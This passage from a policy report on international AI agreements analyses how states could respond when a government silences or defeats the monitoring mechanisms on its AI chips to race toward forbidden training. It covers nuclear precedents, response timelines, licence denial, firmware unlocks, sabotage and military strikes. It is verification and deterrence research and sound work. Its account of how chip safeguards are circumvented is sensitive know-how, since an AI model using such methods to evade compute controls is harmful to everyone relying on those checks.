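As the theory predicts, others recognised the shutdown at once in all four overt episodes, while the two covert projects stayed hidden for years. But early notice did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb, whereas other governments found both covert plants before they had produced any material for a bomb.

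One reason is that the covert builders had to start from an empty site, while North Korea in 2002 already had a reactor and 8,000 fuel rods. The choice of cases also matters, because the table cannot include secret projects that nobody ever found. Six episodes are too few to estimate how often openly shutting off monitoring leads to a weapon, but they show that governments can receive a clear warning years in advance and still fail to prevent one.

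### Where the comparison with AI fails

North Korea's freeze covered only five nuclear facilities, and Iran has declared 22. The world has more than 20 million leading AI chips, according to the estimates cited earlier. Most of those chips do ordinary work. Daley draws on research that contrasts missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, with fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large computing cluster falls in between, because it is as visible as a factory but the same machines may serve customers, permitted research and the armed forces.

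Because AI chips have ordinary uses, a halt in their reporting is harder to interpret than a halt in nuclear monitoring. North Korea had little peaceful reason to unseal its fuel rods, but a state might stop its chips from reporting to protect commercial or military secrets. Daley warns that even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A government might therefore cut off the reports in a crisis without planning any forbidden training.

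Chips are also easier to scatter. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues cautiously assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They also think that satellites and spies, which exposed Fordow and the Syrian reactor, are of limited use for learning what a state's computers are doing. An AI agreement would therefore depend more heavily on reports from the chips themselves.

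The slow response is a more serious problem. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council 53 days after North Korea cut the first seals, and the Council expressed concern 109 days after the cut. A state that started a 90-day training run on the day of the first cut, 21 December 2002, would have finished on 21 March 2003, almost three weeks before the Council spoke. A 29-day run would have ended before the referral. Institutions that respond as slowly as they did in the nuclear cases would be of little use against a verification-only breakout in AI.

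A gap in monitoring would also leave inspectors unable to tell what the chips had computed, unless the chips' logs had survived and could be trusted. Inspectors could still count the chips afterwards and match each one to the registry, which is more than the IAEA can do with centrifuges it never saw. But a chip has no equivalent of the physical record that reactor fuel keeps of how long it has been in use, which is why the IAEA wanted to examine North Korea's fuel in 1994. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s that stopped reporting for 30 days could have done about 10²⁵ FLOP of work, ten times the draft treaty's ceiling, and they would look the same afterwards as chips that had been switched off.

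The gains from an AI breakout are also harder to contain than those from a nuclear one. Each nuclear weapon uses up scarce material, so shutting down North Korea's reactor in 2007 still limited the growth of its arsenal, even after its first test. Destroying Syria's reactor removed the country's only known source of plutonium. But a trained model is a set of files, and once a state has copied them elsewhere, bombing or inspecting the data centre that produced them doesn't undo the breakout. Controlling chips would still help somewhat, because running many copies of a model takes many chips, but nobody could be sure of having found every copy.

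Finally, North Korea, Iran and Syria were all much weaker than the states that confronted them. Israel could bomb the Syrian reactor without starting a war. The main parties to an AI agreement would probably be the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Opposition from Russia and China already makes new measures against Iran unlikely, and an accused AI power with a veto could block measures against itself without help from anyone else. An equal rival could respond by resuming the forbidden work too, an option that the IAEA's members mostly lacked or did not want. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity, and rivals in AI may not be willing to accept it.

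The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban are a closer precedent for bargaining between equals. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley recounts that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Two AI powers that could not agree on who may inspect a data centre that has stopped reporting might likewise exempt their most secret sites, where a loss of monitoring would matter most.

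## What can other parties do with the warning?

In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what governments would do after detecting a breach of an arms control agreement. Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect violations of a proposed nuclear test ban. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his argument that detection alone would not stop a country that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". This argument applies especially well to an overt defeat of chip mechanisms, because the defector has accepted detection from the start and only the expected reaction can deter it.

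In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé sorted the possible reactions to a violation into four kinds: world opinion, political reactions by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation without the agreement, and punitive measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought restorative measures were also a weak deterrent, since a cheat would gain if they failed and be no worse off if they worked. Only punitive measures could leave the cheat worse off, but the injured country would have to bear the burden of them and risk more intense military competition.

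In AI, the restorative measure is for the other parties to resume the development that the treaty forbids. Iklé's objection applies less strongly here because the race itself is dangerous. In the earlier stability model, an evenly matched race is worth 0.68 to each side and compliance is worth 1, so a defector ends up worse off than if it had complied, even if the others only catch up. But restorative measures do not deter a state that values winning three times as much as cooperation.

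### When is a warning timely?

The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets goals for detecting a diversion of nuclear material within one month, three months or one year, depending on the type of material. These goals roughly match the 2022 glossary's estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
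| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either one in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Each goal is at least as long as the estimate beside it, so inspectors could meet the goal and still find that the state had finished the parts. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, because they apply to a state that already has tested factories and exclude the time for transport and final assembly. Even so, the goals include no time for governments to respond.

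A standard for AI should include that time:

latest useful detection = breakout time − response time.

Response time here runs from the confirmed alarm until a measure takes effect. It covers attributing the silence, deciding jointly and acting.

### From alarm to action

The warning times of 87, 117 and 267 days in the earlier examples already subtract three days for confirming the alarm. Confirmation would take slightly longer under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification.

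Attribution means establishing who silenced the chips and why. The government may be breaking out or, like Iran in 2022, trying to gain leverage in talks. A company or foreign hackers may also have acted without its knowledge. Secret evidence can slow attribution. When Russia violated the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, the United States could not reveal how it knew, and the treaty offered no way to share details, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*. Missing heartbeats are much easier to share because every party can check the same gap against the same registry, but they don't reveal the motive.

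Political leaders decide whether a party is complying. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* calls this step verification and distinguishes it from monitoring, which gathers data. Some governments may have little interest in making that judgement. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's violations and East Asian states did little about Iraq's, because neither group felt directly threatened. Other governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in penalties. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) studied four arms control violations, all of which unfolded over years.

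The next table uses illustrative durations to compare parties that have prepared their response with parties that have not. The prepared parties spend seven days on attribution, with five for clarification, one for granting access and one for a first inspection. The unprepared parties take 90 days to attribute the silence and decide, slightly less than the 109 days the Security Council took to express concern about North Korea.

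| Days after the alarm is confirmed | Prepared parties | Unprepared parties |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing the silence | 7 | 30 |
| Deciding jointly | 3 | 60 |
| Acting, until the first effect | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 120 |
| Time left from 87 days of warning | 57 | None (33 days late) |
| Time left from 117 days of warning | 87 | None (3 days late) |
| Time left from 267 days of warning | 237 | 147 |

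The prepared parties act before the forbidden model is finished in all three cases, but the unprepared parties do so only in the longest. Acting before training starts is harder. In the 117-day case, training can begin 27 days after the alarm is confirmed, so even the prepared response takes effect three days into the run. In the 267-day case, training cannot begin until 177 days after confirmation, so even the unprepared parties act 57 days before it starts.

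Based on the same numbers, an AI version of the IAEA's goals might depend on what the state already has when it defects, rather than on the type of material.

| What the state has | Breakout time | Latest useful detection with a 30-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights of a forbidden model, and chips free to run it | None | Always too late |
| Unrestricted chips, enough for a 29-day run | 29 days | Always too late |
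| Unrestricted chips, enough for a 90-day run | 90 days | Day 60 |
| Restricted chips and a secret way to free them | 120 days | Day 90 |
| Restricted chips and no such method | 270 days | Day 240 |

Heartbeats would reveal an overt defeat within hours or days, well before any deadline in the last three rows. Cutting the reporting delay from four days to seven hours would gain less than four days, while preparing the joint decision would gain 57 days. Once chips send regular heartbeats, governments can gain far more time by improving their own procedures than by asking for more frequent reports.

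The deadlines would also have to change over time, because computing power keeps growing while an AI agreement is in force, whereas the chemistry of uranium stays the same. In Gan's example, a country that starts a secret programme 12 months into a pause catches up with the leader after 8.6 months. Detecting the programme after ten months would meet a one-year standard that made sense when the pause began, but the leader would already have lost its lead. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time, ending the pause earlier or adding other safeguards.

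Another option is to slow breakout. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI, but this leaves other parties much less time to respond.

### Responses that leave the defector's chips running

The mildest response is to demand access. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection, and others may watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. The call requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. An accused member could therefore block an inspection of its own sites unless it had to abstain. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website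 of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem with a 15-member council that decides by majority, without vetoes.

Access stops a breakout only if the state backs down. Both drafts require the inspected state to approve the inspectors, so it could stall unless the parties had agreed on a list beforehand. But demanding access has little downside, and refusal is strong evidence that the silence was deliberate.

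Sanctions are slower, because although governments can freeze assets within days, economic damage usually takes months to build up. A training run also needs no imports once the chips and power are in place. Sanctions can still influence a government that is undecided or bargaining. According to Roberts, the US negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in changing North Korea's decisions during its earlier nuclear crisis. Iklé expected them to work better against cautious violators than adventurous ones, and a state that has just defeated the mechanisms on all its chips is probably adventurous.

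Stopping the supply of new chips is easier than stopping the chips a state already has. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete halt in production feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated, but a halt would barely delay a short run. If the defector's fleet would otherwise have doubled in a year and finished the run in 83 days, cutting off new chips from the first day would extend the run by a week, to 90 days. An embargo is more useful against a state that plans a series of larger models.

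### Denying operating licences

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes revoking violators' licences, restricting trade, and using chips that deactivate themselves at a computing limit. Revocation would not stop forbidden training, because the defector has already bypassed the licence checks on the chips it uses for that training.

Denying licences can still hurt a defector that has to free its chips one at a time. If freeing them all takes 180 days and licences expire after 30, five-sixths of the fleet will stop before technicians reach it. Those chips already could not do forbidden work, but they were running permitted research and software for hospitals and banks. Losing these services for months would punish the defector, in Iklé's sense, but would not stop the run.

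The rule for who can issue chip licences can protect an agreement's major members from arbitrary denial, or threaten them with denial if they defect, but it cannot easily do both. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. A defector among those states could then license its own chips. If all the states had to sign, any one of them could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing.

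### Resuming one's own development

Other parties can resume the forbidden work themselves, which would limit the defector's lead but not stop the defector. Under a verification-only agreement, prepared parties could start on day 13, after three days on confirmation, seven on attribution and three on deciding what to do. If they had as many chips as the defector, had their data ready and also needed 90 days for the run, they would finish 13 days after the defector. Unprepared parties would not start until day 93, three days after the defector had finished.

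Under a rule-enforcing agreement, the other parties first have to remove the restrictions on their own chips. Suppose a defector that prepared in secret finishes on day 120. If its rivals need 180 days to defeat the mechanisms on their own chips, they finish on day 283, more than five months later. If they can issue a firmware update that lifts the restrictions within 14 days, they finish on day 117, three days before the defector.

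Such an update would need to use the registry to specify which chips it applies to, because a general release would also unlock any of the defector's chips whose mechanisms still worked, and the defector would no longer have to break them. The update would also have to be valid without the defector's signature.

### Sabotage and military action

Destroying or disabling the defector's computers is the only response discussed here that can stop a determined defector once its chips are free of the mechanisms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which major powers refrain from destabilising AI projects because rivals would sabotage them. It says this dynamic may soon exist and that it is not advocating attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that runs from cyberattacks and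 poisoning models to destroying data centres or chip factories. It argues that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them.

An overt defeat reduces that visibility. The registry would still show where the chips were when they last reported, but the defector could have moved them since. A state preparing to break out also has a strong reason to harden its data centres first, which could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

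A successful strike could delay a defector by a useful amount of time. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take 12. A defector that lost its main site and had no spare would probably need at least that long to resume, and longer if it also lost its chips. If it had already copied a partly trained model elsewhere, it would not have to start from the beginning. Striking a nuclear-armed state would also risk a much larger war.

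Both 2025 drafts allow such attacks under the name "Protective Actions". A state may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

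These rules could limit escalation among states that accept the attacker's evidence, but a major power seems very unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate after a strike on its own territory. The draft by Scher and colleagues also makes an attack procedurally easier than an inspection, because a challenge inspection needs the Council's consent in advance, while a state can attack first and face review later. Scher and colleagues hope that their short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

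The table compares how quickly each response could work once governments choose it. The times are rough estimates, except where they follow from the drafts or the examples above.

| Response | Time to first effect | Effect on the defector |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding access | One day, if the state agrees | Stops it only if it backs down |
| Denying licences | Up to 30 or 90 days | Stops only chips whose licence checks still work |
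| Halting new chips | Days | Slows later growth, but hardly affects a 90-day run |
| Sanctions | Days to impose, months to hurt | Raises the cost |
| Resuming development | Almost none if chips are unrestricted, otherwise weeks or months | Offsets its lead |
| Cyber sabotage | Days to weeks, if prepared | Delays it |
| Military strike | Hours to days, if prepared | Stops work at the sites it destroys |

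### How one defection could unravel the agreement

Under a verification-only agreement, the parties can match a defector immediately, which protects the agreement but could also make it collapse quickly. Aarne and Petrie call this problem a "compute overhang", because the parties hold large numbers of chips that they could immediately switch to forbidden work.

The danger grows with the length of the pause. If every party's computing power doubles each year, a run that took 90 days at the start would take about 22 days after two years. The prepared parties would still begin on day 13, when the defector was more than halfway through. Their 30-day response to stop the defector would come too late, so they would be under strong pressure to resume development immediately, with four times the original capacity and little time for safety tests.

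Fear of such a race might keep parties in the agreement, as the stability model suggests, but only if the potential defector shares that fear. A government that took the risk seriously would be unlikely to defect.

A rule-enforcing agreement breaks down more slowly, but a government whose own chips are still locked down might turn to sabotage sooner than one that could catch up.

The parties could reduce both dangers by giving the defector a way to return to compliance. A state that expects full punishment whether it stops on day 10 or finishes on day 90 has little reason to stop. Under the drafts, Protective Actions must end once the parties confirm that the forbidden work has stopped, or once the state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover if the violator had not gained too large an advantage.

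### The cost of acting on a false alarm

If the silence was an accident, a government that responds by resuming forbidden training is the first to actually break the treaty. The accused state then has good reason to do the same, and the false alarm causes the treaty collapse that monitoring was supposed to prevent.

The stability model gives a rough idea of how sure a government should be before it acts. Responding starts an evenly matched race, worth 0.68, whatever caused the silence. Not responding is worth 1 if it was an accident. If it was a breakout and nobody responds, the defector has a 90% chance of winning, and not responding is worth only about 0.14. Responding is therefore the better choice when the probability of a breakout exceeds

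(1 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.14) ≈ 38%.

In the earlier example, silence at several unconnected sites was 26% likely to be deliberate, too low to justify a race. A refusal to explain the silence or admit inspectors raised the probability to 85%, well above the threshold. The probability of a breakout would be somewhat lower in each case, because a state may silence its chips as a protest.

Governments can also wait briefly for more evidence. If a defector's chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points a month, a week's delay raises it by about 2 points. Even when the probability of defection is 85%, waiting is worthwhile if an extra week would settle the question, because a 15% chance of starting a needless race is worse than the delay. Waiting stops being worthwhile once a defector gains more than about 4 points a week, as it might after a long pause.

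### Automatic or case-by-case responses

The best argument for automatic responses is that a potential defector will believe in them. In the earlier extension of the stability model, a defector gains from an overt defeat if the other parties have less than about a 40% chance of responding in time. A government that has watched years of hesitation over North Korea and Iran might well estimate a lower chance than that. Agreeing on consequences in advance would raise the chance of a timely response and remove much of the 60 days that unprepared parties spend deciding. It would also prevent an accused state from using its seat on a council to delay its own punishment.

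An automatic response needs a trigger that accidents rarely set off. The IAEA accepts a false alarm probability of up to 5% in its statistical tests of nuclear accounts. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every 20 months. That may be tolerable when an alarm leads only to an investigation, but not when it restarts an AI race. The next table applies the earlier illustrative assumptions about mass silences to three possible triggers for one state.

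| Trigger | Average time between false alarms | Share of deliberate shutdowns that set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Any silence of 100,000 chips | 1 year | 100% |
| The same number across several unconnected sites | 20 years | 90% |
| The same, followed by refusal to explain or admit inspectors within three days | 400 years | 72% |

The last trigger looks safe enough for a strong response, although it would miss more than a quarter of deliberate shutdowns. With ten such states, it would produce a false alarm about every 40 years. At secret sites, where an innocent state might refuse inspectors 30% of the time, it would produce a false alarm about every 67 years even with a single state.

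The best argument for case-by-case judgement is that the trigger does not account for why the chips stopped reporting. A state may stop reporting to protest against sanctions or to protect its data centres during a war, and an automatic race would turn a dispute into a breakout. An outsider might also be able to bring down the agreement by cutting a country's network connections during a political crisis, when its government was least willing to admit foreigners. A state that knew the exact trigger could stay just below it.

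These objections are much stronger for responses that cannot be reversed. Governments can resume chip deliveries or lift sanctions after a mistake, but they cannot undo a completed training run or a missile strike. So it makes sense to automate the reversible steps and leave the others to judgement. Daley similarly recommends that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. The loss of monitoring could itself trigger those early steps. The IAEA already treats refused access and missing seals as anomalies without having to prove a diversion.

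The hardest case is a rule-enforcing agreement that leaves the other parties locked down. There, the parties could combine the two approaches. Their chips would unlock by default on day 14 of a mass silence unless the accused state had admitted inspectors or a majority of the other parties had voted to wait. If a defector finished a 90-day run on day 120, the others could finish the same run on day 104. The accused state could not gain time by stalling, and the others would have two weeks to stop the release if the alarm looked false.
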